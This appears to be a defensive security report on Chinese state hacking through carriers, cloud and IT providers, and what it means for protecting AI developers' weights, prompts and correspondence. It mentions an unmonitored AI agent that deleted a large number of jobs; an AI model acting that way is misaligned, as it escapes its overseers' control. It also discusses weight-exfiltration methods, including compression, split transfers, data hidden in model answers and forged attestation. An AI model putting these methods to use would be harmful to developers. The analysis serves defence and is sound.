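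Besides military documents, the hackers took descriptions of how networks were organised and credentials that could give them long-term access. Both are useful for spying and sabotage. Stealing keys that protect traffic between offices is most likely espionage, so if Volt Typhoon was behind KeyDrift, the theft strengthens Horka's view that the group is spying as well as prepositioning.

The short sessions are consistent with the US agencies' finding that Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for years, because hackers who leave with a working password do not need to stay connected. They can return months later through a new chain, and there is no activity to detect in the meantime.

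### How much rests on Lumen

Lumen sells security services, and a report about a stealthy enemy that it tracked for three years is good advertising. Press reports name Lumen among Salt Typhoon's victims, which gives it another reason to show that it can catch Chinese hackers. Other companies cannot easily reproduce Lumen's findings without access to the traffic on its backbone, though these incentives don't mean the findings are wrong.

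The makers of the four products have independently confirmed that attackers exploited the flaws, and Talos separately found KeyDrift in Cisco's systems. The attribution to Volt Typhoon is less well supported because it depends mainly on Lumen's judgement that one group controls Silent Train. Talos's finding of an overlap also relies on Lumen's description of Silent Train for comparison.

The number of victims is also uncertain, because a carrier can see a connection from a relay to a company but not what happened on the company's computers. Lumen learned about the web shells and stolen passwords from investigations inside victims' networks, and it has not published how many of the hundreds it notified had such an investigation. The true total could still be higher. Horka said Lumen's observations were not "a complete census", since Lumen would not see a chain that existed for four hours and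 never crossed its network. For the same reason, the map of victims may partly reflect where Lumen carries the most traffic.

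## What these campaigns imply for firms that host AI workloads

AI developers rely on cloud platforms, carriers, identity services and outside IT suppliers, the kinds of company that Chinese state hackers have been breaking into since about 2012. No Chinese state group is publicly known to have reached an AI developer or AI host through such a provider. The earlier campaigns make it plausible that hackers could get a developer's email, internal documents and customer conversations this way, but they are much weaker evidence that hackers could steal model weights.

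### Whom an AI developer depends on

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is the best-documented example because it had to describe its suppliers to investors before selling shares. Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic built software that distributes its work among these clouds and several types of chip, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier. But a model can run only where there is a copy of its weights, so this probably leaves copies with several suppliers.

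Specialised GPU clouds rent out graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. One of them, CoreWeave, announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic reportedly worth $6.8 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the capefearadvisors newsletter. SpaceX now also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

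Data-centre landlords supply the building, power and cooling, and some also manage the site. TeraWulf's July filing records a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. The newsletter counts this lease among Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic also plans to lease data centres that partners will build and manage for it. An AI developer can depend on a landlord it has no contract with, because the big cloud providers rent space too. Digital Realty, one of the largest landlords, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its clients.

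Carriers connect these sites to one another and to the developer's offices and customers. The developer's staff also need an identity service to log in, such as Microsoft's Entra ID. Whoever fixes their laptops may use a remote-support tool like BeyondTrust's or a management program like N-central. AI firms seldom publish which of these products they use, and doing so would help an attacker.

AI developers pay people, often through outside vendors, to rate and correct their models' answers, a form of outsourcing specific to AI. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through such work between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

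### What a spy would want

Model weights are the obvious target. Training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can also remove the developer's safeguards.

Training code and research know-how are harder to protect because they are not in one place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes them as scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. An intruder who reads researchers' email might therefore learn a good deal without access to a data centre.

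Customers' prompts are closer to what Chinese hackers have usually taken from carriers. An official might ask a chatbot to summarise a confidential memo or draft a negotiating position, and the host then has a copy of the request and the answer. The longer the host keeps these copies, the more a successful intruder could read. Anthropic is nonetheless moving towards 30-day retention for its most capable models so that it can detect attacks that become visible only across many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document.

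A spy would also want credentials, which can open other systems or let the thief use a restricted model without copying it. Business plans would show when a developer expects to finish a model and how much computing power it has ordered. Suppliers already know some of this. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. An intruder at one of those suppliers might learn the same things.

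### Matching the campaigns to AI providers

The grades below measure how closely an AI firm's relationship with a provider resembles the one that hackers exploited, not how likely an attack is.

| Provider | Closest campaign | What comparable access would expose | What would probably stay closed | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | Storm-0558's 2021 intrusion into Microsoft's corporate network | The cloud company's internal documents, and perhaps signing keys | Customers' stored weights, unless a stolen key or account also opens the storage | Partial |
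| Specialised GPU cloud | Cloud Hopper | Whatever the host's administrators can reach, possibly including weights and prompts on running machines | The developer's email, code stored elsewhere and models on other clouds | Partial |
| Data-centre landlord | Salt Typhoon | Unencrypted traffic inside the building, and which client uses which equipment | The contents of servers, and encrypted traffic | Weak |
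| Carrier | Salt Typhoon | Employees' call records and ordinary texts; which sites exchange data, when and how much | The content of encrypted traffic, including weights and prompts | Strong for communications, weak for weights |
| Identity service | Storm-0558's forged logins | Email, documents and any other application that accepts the service's tokens | Systems with a separate login or a second person's approval | Strong |
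| Outsourced IT or software supplier | Silk Typhoon | Mail, files and passwords that the supplier has permission to reach | Training clusters on which the supplier has no account | Strong |
| Remote-management tool | Volt Typhoon's attacks on N-central | Employees' computers and whatever those computers hold | Machines that the tool does not manage | Strong |

The strong grades mostly concern ordinary office systems. An AI researcher's laptop and mailbox work like those of a Treasury official or a lawyer, so the methods that succeeded against the Treasury and law firms should need little change to work against AI researchers.

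Attackers may also be able to reach model weights through office systems. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but will probably confine them to data centres over time. If a laptop holds weights, a breach of the tool used to manage that laptop could expose them.

A GPU cloud resembles the managed service providers in Cloud Hopper because its staff control machines that hold a customer's most valuable data. But the providers' technicians had to log in to clients' servers to do their jobs, so hackers could get in by using a technician's account. A GPU cloud can hand over a bare machine and never log in to it. The customer still has to trust the cloud's staff, who control the hardware and the network, but an intruder would need more than a technician's password.

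Large cloud providers' security varies too much for a campaign against one of them to represent the rest. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Google, Amazon and Oracle had each adopted precautions that Microsoft lacked in 2023.

Hijacking software updates, as in the StormBamboo case and others like it, mostly worked against desktop programs with weak update checks. The method is poorly suited to attacking AI hosts, and a host that installs only signed software would be much less exposed.

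Volt Typhoon's campaign points to a risk of sabotage rather than theft. A state preparing for war might want to be able to shut down an AI data centre, and access to the site's power controls or network management system might be enough, even if the model weights were perfectly protected.

### The closest public cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only modest reassurance, because most victims of the Chinese campaigns remain anonymous. Google did not name the technology companies whose source code the BRICKSTORM hackers took, and Lumen has not published its list of Volt Typhoon's victims, so either group could include an AI firm. Some companies may also prefer not to know whether they were hacked. Lawyers for two large American telecommunications companies told security staff not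 to look for signs of Salt Typhoon, according to an anonymous source in Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025).

One source in the same article said CISA believed that Salt Typhoon might have compromised Digital Realty, which has more than 300 data centres. Eric Hanselman, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, said hackers inside such a company could watch traffic that never crosses the internet backbone, such as data moving from a client's storage into a cloud. Clients may protect this traffic less carefully because it stays off the open internet.

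Nobody has confirmed that the hackers got into Digital Realty, or published evidence that they reached its clients. American agencies' lists of victims did not match. Comcast, the other company named in the article, later said its own investigation had "found no evidence that Salt Typhoon has impacted Comcast" (Claims Journal, 2025).

In 2021, Storm-0558 spent about four months in the corporate network of Microsoft, a major AI host. The hackers did not get in through a provider, however, and the published findings concern login systems and email. No public evidence suggests that they reached AI models.

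In September 2026, Google reported that China-linked hackers were running AI inside cloud environments they had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). This gave them free computing power and made their work harder for outsiders to monitor. The victims were cloud customers, so this case too falls short of theft from an AI developer.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key for several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, a restricted model. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said the contractors had obtained no weights or customer data. The incident has no known link to China, but a state group that broke into the same vendors might have gained the same access and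 been more careful to avoid notice.

### Could hackers reach an AI host through its providers?

The argument that they could has five premises:

1. AI developers give their providers access to something a spy wants.
2. Chinese state hackers can break into providers of these kinds.
3. Access to the provider extends to the valuable material.
4. The hackers can get the material out before anyone stops them.
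5. Chinese agencies want it enough to choose this method over a cheaper one.

Anthropic's contracts support the first premise, and the record since Cloud Hopper supports the second for carriers, IT suppliers and makers of management software. A common and fair objection is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have far better security teams than a phone company that used "cisco" as a router password. Microsoft's failure in 2023 also does not show that its competitors would have failed. But AI developers no longer use only the largest clouds. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that new computing capacity was coming from providers whose security varies in maturity. This gives attackers more places to try, and if several hosts hold copies of the same weights, the security of those weights depends mostly on the least secure host.

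The third premise is the most doubtful for weights. Encryption keeps a carrier, or a hacker on its routers, from reading weights in transit. It also protects stored copies, unless the intruder can obtain the keys. But a model has to be in usable form while it runs, so someone with full control of the machine may be able to read it. Some processors can shield data even from the machine's administrators, but *AI Security Priorities* describes this protection as insufficient for the most sensitive national security work.

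The third premise holds for email and documents without such qualifications. Storm-0558 used its key to open government mailboxes, and Silk Typhoon read customers' mail with a secret stolen from a software supplier. Prompts fall somewhere in between, because they travel encrypted but the host has to decrypt them for the model to answer, and may then store them.

The size of a model's weights gives little protection against theft unless the developer limits outgoing traffic. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which is more than the hundreds of gigabytes APT10 allegedly took in its campaign of direct break-ins from 2006. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry a terabyte in a little over two hours, while one limited to ten megabits per second would need more than nine days. The slower transfer gives the developer more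 time to notice a theft, but it still has to be looking for one. The BRICKSTORM hackers went undetected for more than a year on average.

Source code, plans and a few chosen conversations take up very little space, so size does nothing to protect them.

It is also unclear whether Chinese agencies want model weights enough to try to steal them. Salt Typhoon, Storm-0558 and the other groups that broke into phone carriers mostly sought communications, and none of the published accounts describes anyone searching for an AI model. But APT10 also stole technology, and the BRICKSTORM hackers took source code. Most of these intrusions also began before AI models were as valuable as they are now. Even an agency interested only in communications would have a reason to target an AI host, because it stores its customers' conversations.

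The argument is therefore strong for a developer's correspondence and know-how, and reasonably strong for prompts. For model weights, its strength depends on how each host separates its administrators from its customers' data, and outsiders cannot see how a host does this.

### Distillation as a cheaper way to copy a model

A company can use distillation to imitate a rival's model without breaking into anything. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but American developers' terms of use restrict using their models' answers to train a competitor.

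In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, the agencies said the companies had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic identified campaigns by seven Chinese labs.

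The Chinese companies also used intermediaries, although they didn't have to hack them. The agencies say the companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that combine many developers' models in one service, and grey-market "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from. When an American company blocked one route, the requests automatically switched to another. The Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

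The agencies conclude that distillation significantly reduced the time and money needed to train a leading model. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. If they are right, the companies with the most to gain from stolen weights already had a cheaper way to get part of the benefit, with much less risk than a break-in.

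Some of the advisory's details are less certain than its main claim. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the source models, and those came out in August and September 2025. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

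Distillation is a limited substitute for theft. A distilled model imitates the original on the kinds of question the copier asked, and may be worse at everything else. The copier gets neither the original weights nor the code that produced them. Developers can also make distillation less effective. Anthropic now shows users summaries of some of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, which gives a copier less to train on. In Anthropic's tests, this clearly reduced what a copy gained in coding and hacking skills, but the results for biology were mixed, and the company described the defences as "not yet highly robust".

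Anthropic points out in its August report that better defences against distillation could make break-ins more attractive, because each legitimate or semi-legitimate route the company closes raises the relative value of stolen weights. The availability of distillation is a good explanation for why nobody has publicly documented a theft so far, but it gives little reason to expect that nobody will try.

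### The security-level scale and developers' claims

The scale that most of this debate uses comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary by Irregular, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. They then defined five security levels:

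| Level | Attackers that the system should probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL4 is the most relevant comparison for campaigns like Salt Typhoon's, in which an AI developer might be one target among hundreds. If a Chinese agency made stealing one developer's weights a national priority, protecting them would require SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in May 2026, describes such attackers as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. It is a first attempt to specify what a data centre would need to stop them, and its publication does not mean that anyone has built such a data centre.

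Anthropic introduced its protections for AI Safety Level 3, a level on its own scale, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). They are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine new zero-days. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, could currently withstand such attackers. The company lists ten controls on access to its model weights but redacts caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot judge how well those six work.

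According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy recommends a higher goal for the industry, RAND's SL4. The August report shows that Anthropic's own commitment stops short of that level.

It matters a great deal whether these commitments cover a cloud provider's staff, because a hacker who takes over a provider's administrator account gets that administrator's access. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* raised the question in 2025. After a brief reply from Anthropic's Jason Clinton, the post's best guess was that the company regarded providers' ordinary employees as insiders, and their executives as sophisticated insiders whom the commitment left out.

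Other developers' claims are harder to place on the scale. OpenAI tells countries that want to host its models that it uses hardware-backed security and a "zero-trust" design, which checks every request, even those from inside the network. This list alone does not show which attackers the protections would stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to protecting weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and says that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years.

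Developers may not notice everything that happens on their own machines either. Anthropic disclosed that an employee had given an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and that neither the company's logging of AI use nor its automated monitoring covered the work. The company found out because one of the agents involved deleted a large number of jobs. No hacker took part, and other security systems might have caught one, but a careful spy would have avoided deleting anything.

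Commitments that depend on the type of attacker may also become outdated. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers. If so, criminals may soon be capable of attacks that developers excluded from their commitments because they assumed only states could carry them out.

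Anthropic might still stop some Chinese campaigns, despite the exclusion of state hackers with new zero-days. Salt Typhoon and APT10 relied largely on known flaws, phishing and stolen passwords, which criminals use too. But an AI developer could face the same problem as the Treasury. An attacker could use a zero-day while breaking into a supplier with weaker security, then reach the developer's own defences with a valid login.

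## Which defences limit the damage from a compromised provider

A customer cannot stop hackers from breaking into its provider, but it can limit what the provider's logins can access and for how long, and keep records that would show misuse. Nobody has run a controlled test of these defences against the Chinese groups. Most of the evidence comes from studying known intrusions and asking what would have happened if a given defence had been in place.

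### Narrow, time-limited vendor access

At the invented MSP with 200 clients, one technician's account gave access to every client's network at any hour. Under a stricter arrangement, the account would have no permanent rights, and the technician would get access to one server for two hours when the parts maker reported a fault. Outside those two hours, a thief could not use the technician's stolen password to reach the engineering drawings.

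The NCSC and its partners recommend time-based privileges of this kind for the most powerful accounts. They also advise customers to route all of an MSP's traffic through one dedicated encrypted connection and to require multi-factor authentication for every MSP account used to enter their network. These measures would have made Cloud Hopper much harder, because APT10 relied on administrator accounts that gave access to many clients at all times.

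Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)* describes a system in which customers must explicitly grant resellers the rights to manage their tenants, and those rights expire. Resellers who manage Azure no longer become Global Administrators by default and can at first only read the customer's directory. With these limited rights, the hackers who took over a reseller's account in the Murky Panda case could not have created a user in the customer's tenant. Microsoft acknowledges that the older system was open to attack because its rights were powerful and long-lived. Customers who adopt the new system but leave the old rights in place are still exposed.

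The main drawback of time-limited access is inconvenience. When the rights expire, one of the customer's global administrators has to approve them again, according to Rackspace's *M365 Granular delegated admin permissions (GDAP) Process*. Busy administrators may approve whatever the provider requests. An MSP also needs a way to fix urgent problems overnight, such as a hospital server failure, and attackers will target any emergency account it keeps for this.

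Expiry dates do not remove what an intruder has already added, such as Murky Panda's secrets in the customer's tenant.

### Signing keys in hardware, replaced on schedule

A hardware security module creates signatures on request but is designed never to release the key. An intruder who controls the login service may still be able to request signatures, but only until defenders remove them. Storm-0558, by contrast, had its own copy of Microsoft's key.

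Regularly replacing keys limits the damage if one leaks. Microsoft's failure to retire the stolen key on time is unusually good evidence for this, since retiring it would have worked however the hackers got it. Replacement can cause outages if some services are not updated with the new key in time, so automating it is safer.

Software suppliers can regularly replace the secrets their programs use to log in to customers' tenants, although customers cannot do the same for their cloud provider's secrets. Monthly replacement would have limited how long Silk Typhoon could use a secret stolen from a supplier, unless the hackers were still inside the supplier's systems and could copy the new one.

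Neither measure helps against flaws like the one in Entra ID in 2025.

### Logs the customer owns

The State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion because it had paid for mailbox logs and written its own alerts. Of the defences in this section, this combination has the most direct evidence of working against a Chinese group.

A log is of little use if the intruder can delete it, as Salt Typhoon often did. The NSA and its partners advise carriers to record every privileged command and to send logs over an encrypted connection to a central server where no one can alter them. The NCSC and its partners say an MSP's customers should also have a contractual right to see records of the provider's presence and activity on their network.

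The same guidance describes a simple way to find stolen passwords. The customer changes the passwords of all its sensitive accounts, tells their owners through a channel outside the network, and then watches for failed logins. Someone who tries an old password straight after the change may be an intruder, though some failures will come from forgetful staff and from programs that still have the old password. This method might have exposed the Cloud Hopper hackers known to investigators as the "Tuesday team", who logged in to check that stolen passwords still worked.

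Storing logs costs less than paying people to read them. To reconstruct an intrusion as long as the BRICKSTORM cases, a customer needs to keep its logs for well over a year. Even then, the customer's own logs cannot show a carrier's router copying the customer's traffic.

### Encryption between sites under the customer's own keys

A company with two offices can put an encrypting gateway at each end of the line and keep the keys itself. The carrier then handles only encrypted data, which Salt Typhoon could have copied but not read.

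Many companies let a provider run their encrypted links, and the KeyDrift hackers stole what appear to be the keys for such links from the software that manages them. A customer that wants protection from its provider must therefore run the gateways and key system itself, or at least deny the provider access to them.

Encrypting traffic between offices takes skilled staff, and a mistake with the keys can cut off an office. The encryption gateways also need prompt patching because they are edge devices, which Volt Typhoon usually uses to enter networks. The NSA and its partners recommend deleting the default key-exchange settings and using strong encryption such as AES-256. These measures don't protect an ordinary phone call to someone outside the company. To protect such a call, both people need to use an end-to-end encrypted app.

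### Management systems kept off the internet

Volt Typhoon could exploit the flaws in Versa Director and VeloCloud Orchestrator only where it could connect to those systems from outside.

The NSA and its partners want carriers to manage all their devices over a separate network that customers' traffic cannot enter. Only approved machines should be able to connect to this network, and devices on it should be able to start connections only to the servers that check logins and collect logs. This last restriction makes it harder for an intruder who gets in to move to another router or send data out.

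A separate network costs money, and staff who work from home still need a way into it, which can have its own flaws. Lumen lists "out-of-band platforms", products for reaching equipment over such a network, among the systems Volt Typhoon attacked. Isolation reduces the number of people who can try an attack, but the management system still needs patches and strong logins.

### Eviction in one coordinated step

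Stubbs and colleagues reported that hackers Ericsson had repelled got back in through its supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A customer and its provider therefore have to remove intruders at the same time.

The NSA and its partners advise investigators to record what is running on each device, which connections are open and which files are present before they shut anything down. Investigators should also plan the order of the shutdowns so that the first does not alert the hackers. The customer and provider can agree beforehand who will do what. The NCSC and its partners recommend regular exercises and paper copies of the plan, which also can't be read by a hacker in the email system.

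The evidence is mixed on whether to evict hackers at once or wait. The joint eviction of APT10 in 2017 did not keep the group away from new targets, while T-Mobile seems to have done well by immediately cutting its connection to the compromised provider. Waiting makes most sense when the hackers have had months to build other ways in.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to stop a GPU cloud's administrators, or a hacker using one of their accounts, from reading weights and prompts while a model runs. The processor keeps a customer's work in a protected area and encrypts that area's memory with keys the cloud's software never has. Recent Nvidia systems extend this protection to the GPUs and the links between them.

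The customer also needs to know that the distant machine really has this protection switched on. Remote attestation provides the check. For an AI developer renting a machine, it could work like this:

1. The developer sends encrypted weights to the cloud and keeps the decryption key on its own server.
2. The rented machine starts, and its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
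3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
4. The developer's server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key into the protected area.

This would be a strong defence against an attack like Cloud Hopper on a GPU cloud, because a stolen administrator account would no longer be enough to read the weights. It would not protect the developer's email or prevent leaks caused by flaws in the approved software.

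Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a server with eight GPUs by running the same work with and without confidential computing. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed when answering users and 10 to 13 per cent when training a model. Poor settings raised the loss to 30 or 40 per cent. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests an interest in the result. They did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. They also did not measure traffic between servers, so the slowdown when training a leading model across thousands of machines could be different.

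AI firms have begun to sell the technology. In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said it could no longer see the data that business customers send to its Model Vault service, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the models so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. This would help because attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is trustworthy. A standard proposed by OPAQUE would let model weights run only on approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

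### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply. For the most recent attack, described in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the encrypted data passing through. The same data at the same location always produced the same encrypted output, and these repetitions let them recover the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. They could then make an unprotected machine pass attestation checks, including Nvidia's. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also control the core of the operating system.

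Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat physical attacks as something the companies' products are not meant to stop. Intel told the researchers that an update could not fix the memory encryption in current processors. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that customers have to assess a machine's surroundings separately from its attestation.

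The Chinese groups in the provider campaigns worked remotely, so they could not insert a device into a server. But a signing key taken from one machine can be used to forge attestations for others. An intelligence agency could in principle extract a key from a server it had bought, and hackers inside a cloud provider could use that key to pass off an ordinary machine as a protected one. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only specific processors they know to be in secure buildings, and some services have begun to do this. The customer must then rely on the building's physical security and the cloud provider's list of its own machines, so confidential computing reduces the trust a customer must place in its host but does not remove it.

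### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, so a host can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind, along with a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that an intruder would probably be caught before copying all the weights.

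A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so at 10 megabits per second it takes 800,000 seconds to send, or about 9.3 days. Other changes can undo the benefit of a low limit:

| What the thief sends | Speed limit | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One terabyte | 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| One terabyte | 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| The same file, compressed to a sixteenth of its size | 10 megabits per second | 14 hours |
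| A smaller model of 100 gigabytes | 10 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| One terabyte, split among 100 servers | 10 megabits per second for each server | 2.2 hours |

The compression figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A company that runs a model needs its weights in a form that runs quickly, but a thief can compress them much further and repair the damage later with some extra training. The researchers shrank a small open model about sixteenfold, and after repair it scored 54.9 per cent on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5.

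A larger model, with seven billion parameters, did much worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at roughly tenfold compression, although it received far less repair training. The paper's suggestion that attackers might achieve 100-fold compression or more is based on how closely a bigger model's compressed weights matched the originals, not on a test of how well that model worked. The saving is also smaller if the host already stores its weights in a compact form.

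An attacker's simplest way around a badly designed limit on outbound traffic is to split the model file. Many servers hold copies of a popular model, and each could send a different piece. The limit therefore has to cover all the traffic leaving a site. If a developer's model runs on several clouds, each cloud needs its own limit, and someone has to compare the traffic across them.

A host cannot block all outgoing traffic, because it has to send answers to its users. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who controls up to 200,000 accounts and hides pieces of a model's weights in the answers they receive. Under the paper's formula and assumptions, stealing a model of 1.8 trillion parameters this way would take about 16 years if the answers were only text. Compressing the weights 32-fold would cut this to about six months. If each account also received one image a day, stealing the compressed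 weights would take less than four days. These results depend heavily on guesses, but they suggest that services producing images or video should send them from machines that cannot reach the weights of the main language model.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for data hidden in a model's answers. A separate, trusted server reruns the model on the same question with the same random settings. The two answers should be nearly identical, so unexpected words may contain hidden data. In the paper's example, the check lengthens the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The researchers tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, and it does not cover other routes for theft, such as stolen backups.

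Hosts could also shrink legitimate traffic and then lower the limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed them, which reduced them to about 3 per cent of their original size. Users would get shorter answers, and the host would need computing power for the rewriting.

A hidden mark in a model's weights could help trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues added a mark that recorded when and where a copy was made. It survived further training, but they did not test whether it would survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

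### What a customer cannot fix alone

All of these defences work better when the provider tells clients it has been hacked. The NCSC and its partners want contracts to require MSPs to report suspected as well as confirmed incidents, including those on the provider's own networks. Such a clause would have helped Hewlett Packard Enterprise's clients, if the company had honoured it. But a small firm usually has to accept a large provider's standard terms, so only a legal duty to notify would protect it. Contracts and laws can only make a provider report intrusions it has noticed.

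Microsoft's stolen key was so powerful because a few clouds hold so much data, and customers also have little control over that concentration. Dividing work among several clouds helps a company if one of them suffers an outage or sabotage, but an AI developer that does so may have more copies of its model weights to protect.

Customers cannot patch their carrier's routers. They depend on the carrier, or a regulator with power over it, to get flaws fixed, including old ones such as the 2018 flaw that the NSA and its partners saw hackers using.

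Anthropic's September 2026 threat report found that AI has narrowed the gap between individual hackers and states, which makes these delays more dangerous. Software makers can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers strike. This should help a cloud company that can install a fix everywhere within days. It does much less for carriers that install fixes slowly, like those that Salt Typhoon entered through old Cisco flaws. Writing the fixes faster would not have protected those carriers, and attackers who use AI to study a new fix may work out sooner how to exploit the devices that still lack it.
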